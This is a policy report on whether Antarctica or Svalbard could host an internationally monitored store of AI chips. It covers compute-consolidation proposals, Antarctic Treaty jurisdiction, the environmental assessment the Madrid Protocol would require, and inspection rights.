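# Antarctica and Svalbard as sites for an international store of AI chips

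## Why anyone would put AI chips on remote treaty land

Antarctica and Svalbard are polar territories whose legal status rests on international treaties. Antarctica has no generally recognised sovereign, and Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago, belongs to Norway under the terms of a 1920 treaty. Several proposals for limiting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would have governments gather powerful AI chips in a small number of monitored facilities. Rival powers that do not trust one another to hold the chips might prefer to put these facilities on land that none of them controls in the ordinary way.

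### Why the chips matter

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running large AI models. It does many multiplications in parallel. A company training a leading model runs thousands of these chips together for weeks or months. Chips differ widely in speed, so researchers measure stocks of them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022.

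Programs and trained models are easy to copy, and researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs. Chips are harder to hide and much harder to make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain that depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the advanced logic chips inside them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make those logic chips. China's emerging domestic chip industry is a partial exception.

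*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that governments track AI chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. A covert data centre may escape detection, and developers are learning to spread a single training run over many sites, none of which need look suspicious. The chips are made in a handful of factories. Inspectors can count them there, or at the data centres that already hold them, and then check that they stay put.

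### Consolidation in the 2025 draft agreement

Consolidation means moving AI chips to a small number of declared, monitored facilities, or registering them there. A paper by Scher and colleagues includes a full draft treaty for this, with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose staff regard artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors runs above 10²². *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several other designs, including Belfield's plan for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and places them all at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

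Article V of the MIRI draft would require each party to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in its jurisdiction and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Inspectors would need to be able to reach these facilities, and the draft suggests locating them within 12 hours of an international airport. Each party would also submit a register of the chips and update it at least every 90 days. Any transfer of chips would need 14 days' notice and approval from the coalition's technical body.

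The draft would move fewer chips than the word "consolidation" suggests. Large data centres may stay where they are if their operators can add the necessary security and monitoring; the paper's appendix suggests this would apply to sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Clusters below 1,000 would move into a manageable number of larger facilities. Owners would keep title to their chips, and those whose chips had moved would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft's basic scheme therefore does not include a polar site, and it could leave much of the world's AI computing power at home.

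The figure of 16 comes from a calculation about how much a hidden cluster could achieve. An H100 performs 989 × 10¹² operations per second at 16-bit precision. Scher and colleagues assume training in 8-bit numbers, which doubles the rate, and 50 per cent utilisation, which halves it again:

16 × (989 × 10¹²) × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that rate, someone with 16 undeclared H100s could reach 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring starts, in about 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴, the level the draft prohibits, would take two years. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so nearly all private individuals would be below the limit.

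It is less certain how well the limit would hold. Scher and colleagues think that governments can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. Unless the draft's separate restrictions on research stopped that trend, the size of cluster worth monitoring would shrink at the same pace.

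### Cold stores and working sites

Consolidated chips could be held in either a working site or a cold store, and Article VII of the draft provides a use for each. A working site is a data centre where pooled chips may go on running existing AI models while inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic confirm that nobody is using them for prohibited training. If the technical body judges that these checks cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must continually verify that they stay off. A cold store is a facility that keeps chips switched off and sealed.

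A site that runs AI chips is a large industrial plant. *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes one under construction in the Arctic part of mainland Norway. Epoch AI projects that in the last quarter of 2026 the site will have computing power equal to about 265,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 92 megawatts of power for the computing equipment and a capital cost of $3.5 billion. A cold store, where the same chips would be kept switched off, would need guards, seals and a dry room, but very little electricity.

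Some working sites might be much smaller. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin School by Ben Harack and others, outlines a verification scheme that needs a "mutually verified" data centre able to run computations without exposing private data. Inspectors could use it to rerun a sample of the work that another data centre had declared and check whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure of this kind "a tall order", since every party must believe that its secrets will not leak from the building. The need for that trust is one of the better reasons for wanting neutral ground.

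The case for a cold store is weaker for AI chips than for seeds. Seeds can stay useful in a freezer for decades, but an AI chip typically has a working life of a few years, so a sealed deposit steadily loses value to its depositor. Scher and colleagues consider the harsher alternative of destroying chips. They estimate that if governments also dismantled the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it had lost. They prefer to keep the chips because permitted uses are valuable. A cold store gives up those uses but leaves the chips intact, so it makes sense mainly as a temporary measure or for chips that their owners will not agree to destroy.

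### What a host state can do

The host state is the state that governs the land on which a facility stands. It commands the police and decides who may enter the country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) explains that, under the principle of territoriality, a host state can often claim legal jurisdiction over a data centre because the building is on its territory. Even if a treaty promises inspectors access and owners title to the chips, a host that stops honouring it can expel the inspectors and keep the chips.

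North Korea expelled the IAEA's nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a few days later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions that followed did not stop its weapons programme. The equivalent danger in AI is breakout, in which a country leaves or breaks an agreement and uses the chips before others can respond. Storing the chips together shows everyone where they are, but it also puts them all within reach of whoever holds the land.

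A host that seized a working site could exploit it quickly. At the efficiency assumed in the calculation above, the 265,000 H100-equivalents projected for Narvik would perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over an hour. Real training runs lose efficiency at that scale, and the strongest models take far more than 10²⁴ operations, so the figure is only a rough indication of speed. Chips in a cold store would take longer to exploit, because the host would first have to install them in a data centre with enough power and cooling, but they might be easier to carry away. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that standalone chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle.

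Governments have started to face the same problem in ordinary commerce. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced deals for very large AI data centres in the Gulf, reportedly including up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year for the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* considers how bargaining power might shift afterwards. Washington could withhold export licences, and the Gulf states could freeze payments or even "try to seize control of the chips". A host can also benefit without going that far. Brookings notes that local law may let a government force a company to disclose data or alter its operations, and that the host has leverage in any later dispute because relocating is expensive.

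Keeping the chips at home does not remove the difficulty, since each great power would then host its own. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could consolidate chips through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes with compensation. A government with that power could use it again later for a purpose the other parties disapprove of. The draft relies on deterrence to prevent this. According to its commentary, consolidated chips would be easier to disable, or to "destroy" in the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. The threat may be credible against a small state, but it is much less believable between the United States and China, since each would be threatening to attack a nuclear power.

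Better chips might eventually make the choice of land less important. If every AI chip had a lock that several governments had to renew, a host that seized the building would soon be left with chips that didn't work. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the international proposals depend on tools, including on-chip metering and hardware-enabled enforcement, that do not yet exist at the standard required. Scher and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Aarne and others, estimate that robust versions would take two to five years to develop. Until then, verification depends on people and cameras inside the building, and therefore on whoever has the power to remove them.

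The remedy this report examines is to put the chips on land where no state has that power, or where the only state that has it is bound by treaty. Even on ownerless land, a company running a facility would still answer to the government of its home country, because states can also claim jurisdiction through nationality. Commentators have proposed a milder alternative for the Gulf, the "data embassy", under which data stored in a foreign data centre would fall under American jurisdiction. That would change which law applies to the data, but the host's police would still be just outside the facility.

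### The two places

Antarctica, the continent around the South Pole, covers about 14 million square kilometres, nearly all of it under ice. It has no permanent inhabitants, but a few thousand scientists and support staff live at its research stations in summer, and roughly a thousand stay through the winter. Seven states (Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom) claim parts of it, and most other countries recognise none of these claims. The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states signed in 1959, sets the dispute aside without settling it. The states that can vote at the treaty's meetings, called Consultative Parties, make decisions by consensus. *Antarctica Strategic Competition's Next Frozen Frontier*, a paper on American defence interests, notes that the United States, Russia and China have equal voting power. In *Antarctica beyond Consensus*, a conference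 abstract, Kelly credits the system with managing the continent for over sixty years without a standing army, but argues that states increasingly use the consensus rule to block decisions.

Svalbard lies in the Arctic Ocean, about halfway between the northern coast of Norway and the North Pole. Its islands cover some 61,000 square kilometres and have somewhat under 3,000 inhabitants, most of them in the town of Longyearbyen. A governor appointed by the Norwegian government administers the archipelago. The Svalbard Treaty of 1920, in force since 1925, recognises Norway's full sovereignty over it and attaches conditions to that sovereignty. Many people wrongly believe that Svalbard has no sovereign or that the treaty's signatories own it jointly, perhaps because foreigners can settle there without a visa and a Russian state company runs a mining town, Barentsburg, under rights that the treaty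 protects. Norwegian law applies in Barentsburg too.

Svalbard's reputation as a safe place for valuables comes largely from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened near Longyearbyen in 2008 to hold duplicate samples from the world's crop collections. The Arctic World Archive, in a former mine nearby, stores data offline on film and runs no AI chips, but TechRadar's *10 extreme data centers that look straight out of a sci-fi movie* includes it.

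No published proposal for consolidating AI chips appears to name Antarctica or Svalbard. The MIRI draft has each party consolidate chips within its own jurisdiction. It deliberately avoids recommending sites away from population centres, partly because modern data centres are already near cities, and mentions third countries only as an option for parties worried about withdrawal. The idea of a polar chip store is for now an analogy to the Antarctic Treaty and the seed vault.

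## Who governs in Antarctica, and whether a chip facility would be allowed there

Antarctica's main legal attraction is that a site there might have no host state. The Antarctic Treaty only partly provides such a site, because the governments that signed it kept their own positions on who owned the continent.

### The claims and the freeze

The seven claimant states had all made their claims before the treaty. Most of the claims are wedges that narrow towards the South Pole.

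| Claimant state | Sector, by longitude | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 25°W to 74°W | Chile, United Kingdom |
| Australia | 45°E to 160°E, apart from the French wedge | none |
| Chile | 53°W to 90°W | Argentina, United Kingdom |
| France | 136°E to 142°E | none |
| New Zealand | 160°E to 150°W | none |
| Norway | 20°W to 45°E | none |
| United Kingdom | 20°W to 80°W | Argentina, Chile |

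No country claims the sector between 90° and 150° west. Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom all claim the area between 53° and 74° west, which includes most of the Antarctic Peninsula. Their overlapping claims led to confrontations in the 1950s. Argentine forces fired warning shots at a British party in 1952, and a year later British marines captured two Argentine sailors on Deception Island. The United Kingdom took the dispute to the International Court of Justice in 1955, but Argentina and Chile refused to accept the court's jurisdiction, and the cases lapsed.

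Article IV of the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961) deals with these claims in two paragraphs, the first of which protects three legal positions. A claimant state gives up nothing by joining the treaty. A state that has made no claim but has a "basis of claim", such as a record of exploration, keeps that basis; the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) lists the United States and Russia as the countries that maintain one. Finally, no party has to change its position on whether to recognise another state's claim.

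The second paragraph of Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty freezes territorial claims. Nothing anyone does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim or create rights of sovereignty, and no party may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. These rules leave some room for interpretation. Norway had never defined how far inland its sector ran, and in 2015 it announced that the sector reached the Pole.

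This second paragraph mostly helps a chip facility. If the United States and China built a store in the Australian sector and ran it for thirty years, they would acquire no right to the ground, so Australia could tolerate the building without damaging its legal position. Australia would still maintain that the building stood on Australian soil under Australian law, and the United States and China would still disagree. Governments already accept such disagreements. The United States runs McMurdo, the largest station on the continent, in the sector that New Zealand claims, and both China and Russia have stations in the Australian sector.

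Antarctica therefore has no sovereign in the view of governments that recognise no claims, but Australia considers itself sovereign over the part it claims. The builders of a chip store could not get secure title to their site, because there is no land registry that all the parties would accept. They would occupy the land only because others tolerated it. Claimant states are careful to protect their claims. When Argentina ratified the 1991 environmental protocol, for example, it added a declaration, printed in the United Nations treaty series, tying its acceptance to Article IV.

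Building in the unclaimed sector would avoid a dispute with a claimant, though the United States and Russia have reserved the right to make claims of their own. Throughout Antarctica, claims are frozen only as long as the treaty lasts. If it collapsed, all seven claims and both reserved rights would remain, and the state whose staff were inside the store would have possession of it.

In 1948 the United States proposed a United Nations trusteeship over Antarctica, administered by seven countries, which would have brought the continent closer to being international land. Argentina, Australia, Chile, France and Norway, which all claim territory there, rejected the proposal. An agreement to give a chip store truly international ground would raise the same question again.

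### Whose courts would hear a theft of chips

Suppose an Indian technician working for an American contractor at a Chinese-run chip store in the Australian sector steals processors that belong to a South Korean company. India could claim jurisdiction because the thief is Indian, and Australia could claim it because it considers the sector Australian territory. South Korea might assert an interest because its company owns the processors, China because the station is Chinese-run, and the United States because the technician's employer is American.

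Article VIII of the treaty settles such a contest for only a few groups of people. Inspectors designated by a Consultative Party, scientists on exchange between stations, and the staff accompanying either group are subject only to the courts of their own nationality for anything they do while in Antarctica on that work. The technician belongs to none of these groups. For everyone else, the article leaves each government's position on jurisdiction unchanged and requires the governments concerned to "immediately consult together" if they disagree. Article IX allows the parties to adopt further measures on jurisdiction, but they have never agreed on a general code.

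In practice the suspect's own country usually handles the case, partly because national programmes fly their own people home. In October 2018 a Russian engineer stabbed a Russian colleague at Bellingshausen Station, on an island that Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom all claim. Russia took him back to St Petersburg and opened a case there. Jurisdiction was simple because the suspect, the victim and the station were all Russian, but a shared chip facility would mix nationalities by design. Some countries' laws also cover crimes by foreigners. American criminal law, for example, covers certain offences by or against Americans in places outside any country's jurisdiction, so American prosecutors might have a claim if the stolen chips had belonged to an American.

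If an inspector protected by Article VIII stole chips or copied a trained model from a working site, only the inspector's own country could prosecute, and that country might have ordered the theft. Inspectors under a separate AI agreement would not have this protection automatically. Their governments would have to designate them under the Antarctic Treaty as well, or write new rules for them.

Ownership of the chips is simpler than ownership of the site. Nothing in the treaty transfers title to movable property, so a company that owned its processors in Seoul would still own them in Antarctica. Enforcing that title is harder, especially against a government. The company could sue a thief or a contractor in its home courts, but if a government took the chips, state immunity would probably keep the matter out of ordinary courts and leave it as a dispute between states.

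Article XI covers such disputes over the treaty but can't force a settlement. The states concerned must consult and look for a peaceful way to settle. They can go to the International Court of Justice only if every state in the dispute agrees to it in that case, so a government that had seized a chip store could decline to appear. It would then only have to keep seeking a settlement.

### How the parties decide

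Of the 58 states that had joined the treaty by 2024, 29 are Consultative Parties. The twelve original signatories have that status permanently. Under Article IX, a later member gains it by showing "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica. Since the 1990s, it must also have ratified the environmental protocol. The existing Consultative Parties decide whether it qualifies.

The countries with a vote are an odd group to decide on an AI chip facility. They include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but also Uruguay and Bulgaria. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are both buying many AI chips, joined the treaty only in 2024 and have no vote. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not a party to the treaty.

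The Consultative Parties meet once a year. They adopt binding decisions, called measures, by consensus, but a measure takes effect only once the governments of all the Consultative Parties entitled to attend the meeting have approved it. The British government, for example, presented the measures from the July 2025 meeting in Milan to Parliament in February 2026 (UK government, *The Antarctic Treaty*, 2026). For routine measures, the parties often speed up approval by treating silence as consent. Approving a difficult measure can take decades. The parties agreed an annex on liability for environmental emergencies in 2005, but only 20 of the 29 had approved it by 2024, and it is still not in force.

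Amending the treaty itself is at least as hard. Under Article XII, every Consultative Party must agree to an amendment and then ratify it. Since 1991, thirty years after the treaty took effect, any Consultative Party has also been able to call a review conference, which can approve an amendment by a majority of the parties present, including a majority of the Consultative Parties. All the Consultative Parties must still ratify the amendment. If it has not come into force within two years, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later.

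Leaving the Antarctic Treaty lawfully would therefore take at least four years from the conference, much longer than North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty took. No party has ever called such a conference. But a state attempting a breakout could take the chips without leaving the treaty first, and argue about Article XI afterwards.

The treaty binds only the states that have joined it, so Singapore and Israel, for example, have no obligations under it. Lawyers disagree about whether some of its rules, such as peaceful use, have become customary law that binds everyone. Article X commits the parties to make "appropriate efforts", within the limits of the United Nations Charter, to see that nobody acts against the treaty's purposes. If an outside state built its own data centre on the ice, the parties could respond with diplomatic pressure and perhaps sanctions, but the article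 sets up no police force to remove the facility.

### Deadlock, and the meeting in Hiroshima

Consensus has become harder to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as both countries have a vote. Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026) reports that two applications for consultative status had stalled by May 2026, because Ukraine was blocking Belarus's and China and Russia were blocking Canada's. The same article describes a more damaging failure in the commission that regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean, which also works by consensus. There, China and Russia had blocked the renewal of a conservation measure for krill, the small crustaceans on which much of the ecosystem feeds. According to the minutes of the 2025 treaty meeting, several parties linked the measure's lapse to the region's largest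 krill catch in decades.

The krill case matters for the design of a chip store because the krill rule had an end date. Under a consensus system, a single objector can block the renewal of a time-limited rule.

All 29 Consultative Parties attended the 48th consultative meeting, held in Hiroshima from 11 to 21 May 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) reports no consensus on admitting Canada, Belarus or Türkiye. The best-known proposal was to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species. The treaty system's scientific committee had assessed the bird as endangered under guidelines adopted by the parties' own environmental committee. The proposal failed even though an "overwhelming majority" supported it. Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026) names China and Russia as the opponents.

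The parties did set up two new specially protected areas, revise the management plans of thirteen others, and adopt a resolution urging governments to make better use of the electronic system in which they declare their activities. Hong (2026) notes in *Antarctic Tourism After ATCM 48* that the meeting produced no finished set of rules for tourism but did discuss concrete ways to regulate and monitor it. Talks on tourism continue in a working group, and the next meeting is in Incheon, South Korea, from 17 to 27 May 2027.

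A recommendation on penguins failed to pass even after scientific review, so a measure giving special status to a store of strategically vital chips would be unlikely to pass. Even if the United States and China agreed on an Antarctic site, Russia, Ukraine or Argentina could each block any measure by refusing consent. The public would see little of the debate, because the meetings are closed to the media (Press and McGee, 2026, *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*).

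The parties decide by consensus, so a new measure forbidding AI chips in Antarctica would need the consent of any state already building a facility there. Whether the parties could stop the facility therefore depends on whether existing rules require their collective permission, which they do not for most activities.

### An application under the Madrid Protocol

A builder would have to comply with the Madrid Protocol, the 1991 environmental agreement to the Antarctic Treaty, which took effect in 1998. Article 2 of the Centre for International Law's *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) designates the continent as "a natural reserve, devoted to peace and science", but activities other than science can be lawful, because the operative articles apply to scientific programmes, tourism and "all other governmental and non-governmental activities". Neither the Protocol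 nor the treaty mentions computing. The only category of activity that the Protocol bans entirely is mineral resource activity, apart from research. The treaty also prohibits military measures, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste.

The first step is to find a responsible government. Each treaty party must notify the others in advance of expeditions by its ships or nationals, expeditions that it organises or that leave from its territory, and stations that its nationals occupy. The same party must carry out the environmental assessment. If several parties plan an activity together, they nominate one of themselves to coordinate it. An international chip store would therefore have a lead state, whose officials would run the procedure and whose aircraft would probably supply the site. That state would gain no new right to the land, but it would gain much of the practical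 control that the choice of Antarctica was meant to deny to everyone.

The lead state's officials would then place the project in one of three classes under Annex I:

- If they expect less than a "minor or transitory" impact, the activity may go ahead at once.
- If they expect a minor or transitory impact, they prepare an Initial Environmental Evaluation, which must cover alternatives and cumulative effects. The activity may then proceed with suitable monitoring.
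- If they expect more than that, they must prepare a Comprehensive Environmental Evaluation and send the draft to all the parties.

The Protocol does not define "minor or transitory" and leaves that judgement to national procedures. A cold store in a spare room at an existing station might need only an Initial Evaluation, or none. A new building for hundreds of thousands of chips, with a runway and living quarters for guards, would surely need a Comprehensive Evaluation. A site that ran its chips would need one at almost any useful size because of its power plant and waste heat. *International Fundamentals of Legal Regulation of the Data Center Industry* (Shumakova, 2025) cites Norwegian research that puts the temperature of waste heat from data centres at 40 to 50°C with air cooling and 60 to 80°C with liquid cooling. That heat can warm houses elsewhere, but on an ice sheet it would have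 to go into the air or the ice. Article 3 requires the parties to plan their activities to avoid significant changes in the glacial environment.

A Comprehensive Evaluation has to describe the alternatives to a project, including not carrying it out. This would be difficult for a chip facility, which could be built almost anywhere, unlike a South Pole telescope that needs the polar sky. The lead state would have to argue for Antarctica on the grounds that it is politically neutral. Annex I does not rule out this argument, since the final decision takes into account "other relevant considerations" besides the evaluation.

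The Protocol gives the other parties 90 days to comment on the draft, which must reach the Committee for Environmental Protection at least 120 days before the next consultative meeting. For the Incheon meeting, which opens on 17 May 2027, the deadline would be 17 January. The lead state may not take its final decision until the meeting has had a chance to consider the draft, and it must publish the final version at least 60 days before work starts. Construction could begin in late July at the earliest, but that is the middle of the polar winter, so in practice it would wait for the summer season at the end of the year. The wait for the meeting alone would take up the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for consolidation.

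The other parties can criticise the draft at the meeting, and the final version must respond to their comments. But they do not vote on it, and they cannot delay the decision for more than 15 months after the draft goes out. Once the procedure is over, the lead state decides. A Consultative Party that wants to build a chip facility therefore needs no one else's approval, unless it wants something that existing rules do not provide, such as special legal status for the site.

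Opponents do have one legal recourse, compulsory arbitration under the Protocol, which is stronger than anything in the treaty. It covers the articles on mining, environmental assessment and emergency response, and most of the annexes. A party that objected to the assessment of a chip site could demand consultations, wait twelve months, and then take the lead state to a three-member tribunal whose award is binding. In an urgent case, it could ask for an emergency tribunal without waiting. The parties to the dispute must form this tribunal within weeks, and it must rule on provisional measures within two months of its chair's appointment. If the tribunal judged that it probably had jurisdiction, it could order the builder to stop to prevent serious environmental harm.

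However, Articles 2 and 3 are not open to compulsory arbitration, so an opponent could not force a ruling on whether a store of AI chips belongs in a reserve for peace and science, or on whether the project respects the environmental principles. The opponent would have to show that the lead state had done the assessment badly or broken an annex. The tribunal also cannot rule on anything within Article IV of the treaty, so it could not decide whose land the building stood on.

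The lead state would have a weak case for using Annex I's emergency exception to avoid the procedure. The exception covers emergencies that require immediate action and relate to the safety of human life or of "equipment and facilities of high value". AI chips are certainly valuable enough, and a government might argue that a crisis over AI justified flying them to Antarctica first and providing a full explanation within 90 days. But chips already stored safely in Texas or Guizhou would not need to be moved immediately to protect them.

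Annex III, on waste, would add steady costs. Whoever generates waste must remove batteries, fuel, lubricating oil, most plastics and anything with harmful levels of heavy metals from the treaty area. Visitors may not bring in polystyrene packaging, and parties must discourage PVC, a common insulator for cables. Users of a site must clean it up when they leave, unless removal would do more harm than leaving things in place. These duties are manageable, and every research station has them. But because AI chips age quickly, a store that kept taking deposits would have to ship old hardware out about as fast as it brought new hardware in. A cold store also could not become a permanent dump for chips that the great powers had agreed to retire.

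Shumakova's article, one of the few legal studies of polar data centres, finds the present rules insufficient and calls for special international instruments, including certification and reporting throughout a data centre's life. The article surveys environmental agreements more than it applies them to a particular project. The steps above still support part of its criticism, because the Protocol provides a way to assess a data centre's fuel tanks and drainage but no test for whether the computing inside is desirable.

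### Whether computing counts as science

A government proposing a working site would be tempted to call it a research facility, because the Protocol gives priority to scientific research in planning activities and Article II of the treaty guarantees freedom of scientific investigation. Neither text defines science, and AI systems now design proteins and prove theorems, so it would be hard to argue that the chips do no scientific work.

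Antarctic stations also have computers already. DatacenterDynamics' *Connecting the South Pole* describes a new building for McMurdo with a floor for data equipment. The floor is split into three caged areas, one for running the station, one for the ground equipment of American satellite networks, and one for scientific computing and local broadcasting. All of this equipment supports work that has to happen in Antarctica, as does the ice-core store at Concordia Station, which keeps samples for future researchers.

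A pooled AI site lacks a scientific connection to Antarctica, because training or running a language model there has no scientific advantage over doing it elsewhere. The Protocol refers to preserving "the value of Antarctica as an area for the conduct of such research", with particular weight on research essential to understanding the global environment. Using the chips for research is not enough to qualify the site, since any university's server room would then qualify too.

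Article III of the treaty also makes it hard to claim that the facility is scientific. The parties agree, as far as feasible, to exchange research plans and scientific staff and to make observations and results "freely available". A government that made the claim would have to accept this duty of openness, which the facility exists partly to avoid. A working site would hold the secret models and data of companies and governments, and much of its engineering would go into keeping them secret. A cold store would have no results to share.

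The honest course would be to declare the facility as an "other governmental activity", which the Protocol allows. Research would take priority over it, and it would be politically vulnerable, but it would not depend on a definition that other parties could dispute at every annual meeting.

Commercial computing has already arrived in this way on a very small scale. The Russian hosting company RUVDS lists Bellingshausen Station among 23 data centres where customers can rent servers. When it announced the project, its chief executive did not rule out "a kind of beta test of commercial use", according to DatacenterDynamics' *Russian hosting firm RUVDS to send server to South Pole*. In November 2026 the company announced a floating data centre on an expedition ship in Antarctica. CNews' *Россия развернет плавучий ЦОД в Антарктике* (2026) reports that anyone will be able to use it. *Сотни виртуальных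 машин посреди льдов и океана* (VerKo, 2026) gives its capacity as hundreds of virtual machines, which are rented shares of a server. A handful of ordinary servers could supply that many.

These ventures show that a company can add a little paid computing to an existing expedition, but they are poor evidence of how the treaty parties would treat a site with tens of megawatts of equipment. The chips might instead be kept on a ship, since Article VI of the treaty preserves rights on the high seas within the treaty area. But a ship is subject to the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, so the chips would still have something very like a host state.

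### What can change from 2048

The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. That year comes from the Madrid Protocol, which took effect on 14 January 1998 and has a clause allowing a special review after fifty years. Until then, the parties can change the Protocol only by unanimous agreement of the Consultative Parties.

From January 2048, any Consultative Party may request a conference to review the Protocol. To adopt an amendment, the conference needs a majority of all parties to the Protocol, including three-quarters (at least 20) of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties when the Protocol was adopted in 1991. The amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties ratify it, including all 26 of those states.

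If membership stays the same, only Bulgaria, Czechia and Ukraine, which gained their votes after 1991, will lose their veto in 2048. The United States, China, Russia and all seven claimant states will still be able to block an amendment by refusing to ratify it.

The ban on mining has extra protection because it continues unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force, and any proposal to lift it at the conference must include one. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, a group of environmental organisations, calls this "an extremely high bar" in *Introducing the Protocol* and thinks any change in 2048 very unlikely. The coalition campaigns for the Protocol, but the number of votes required supports its view. A frustrated state has one way to leave the Protocol. If the conference adopts a change to the mining ban and it has not taken effect within three years, any party may give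 notice to withdraw, and is free of the Protocol two years later. Even if the conference voted in 2048, no party could leave this way before 2053.

A party that left the Environmental Protocol would still be bound by the Antarctic Treaty, including its freeze on territorial claims. It would no longer have to carry out an environmental evaluation for a data centre, or answer to the arbitral tribunal for skipping one.

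## The military ban and the right of inspection in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty is an arms control agreement as well as a truce over territorial claims. It bans military activity on the continent and allows the Consultative Parties to inspect one another's stations. A chip facility would have to comply with the ban, but its users might benefit from the inspections, because any agreement to pool AI chips needs a way to check on the chips.

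### What Articles I and V prohibit

Article I permits only peaceful uses of Antarctica. It prohibits "any measures of a military nature" and gives bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples. Its second paragraph allows military personnel and equipment for scientific research or "any other peaceful purpose". Several countries use this exception every summer, because their armed forces have the ships and aircraft that can reach their stations. During Operation Deep Freeze 2026, a heavy-lift ship chartered by the US Military Sealift Command reached McMurdo on 4 February with a 65-ton floating causeway (Cannon, 2026, *MSC Concludes Operation Deep Freeze 2026 Cargo Operations in Antarctica*). The US Coast Guard icebreaker *Polar Star* spent 55 days below the Antarctic Circle on the same operation (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). A military transport could therefore deliver AI chips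 lawfully if the facility receiving them was peaceful.

Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. William Muntean, who led an American inspection in Antarctica in 2020, points out that it does not ban nuclear power in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A reactor could lawfully power a working site if its operator shipped the spent fuel out.

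Article V also provides that if all the Consultative Parties join a later international agreement on nuclear energy, the rules of that agreement automatically apply in Antarctica. A similar clause would be useful for AI, but the treaty has none for computing, so an AI agreement would bind only the states that had joined it.

### Whether AI chips would be a military measure

The second paragraph of Article I supports the view that a chip store would be peaceful. If an air force transport plane is lawful when it carries scientists, then the purpose of equipment matters more than who owns it or what else it could be used for. AI chips are commercial goods, governments would be gathering them to keep them out of an arms race, and chips in a cold store would not be computing.

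An objector would start from the words "peaceful purposes only" in Article I. Muntean argues that many readers take the article too narrowly, because it bans all non-peaceful use and gives military measures, such as bases and weapons tests, only as an example. On this reading, the objector would have to prove only that the store had a hostile purpose, not that an AI chip is a weapon. Armed forces use AI chips to analyse intelligence, and the models that run on them can help with cyberattacks. Governments would be pooling the chips because of their strategic value, and the MIRI draft relies partly on the threat of disabling or destroying them to deter cheating. If soldiers also guarded the building, it would start to look like a fortification.

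The case for calling the use peaceful seems stronger for a cold store that rival powers control jointly, since none of them could use it in a war without the others' consent. At a working site, whether the use was peaceful would depend on the workload. The same chips could run a translation service, which would be peaceful, or a targeting system for a defence ministry, which would not.

Nobody has the authority to settle the question. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes that the treaty has a technical secretariat in Buenos Aires but no administrative body to oversee implementation. Each government would interpret the treaty for itself and would need a way to find out what was in the building.

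### What Article VII allows

Under Article VII, each Consultative Party may appoint observers, who must be its own nationals, and must give their names to the other Consultative Parties. These observers have "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". Stations, installations and equipment must be open to them at all times. Ships and aircraft must also be open to them wherever they load or unload, so inspectors could check a shipment of chips as it arrived. Any Consultative Party may also observe any area from the air at any time.

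A government that wants to inspect doesn't need a vote or an invitation. Under Article IX, the parties may use their treaty rights whether or not they have agreed on measures to facilitate them. A deadlocked annual meeting therefore can't suspend inspections, which makes the right more secure than anything in the system that depends on consensus.

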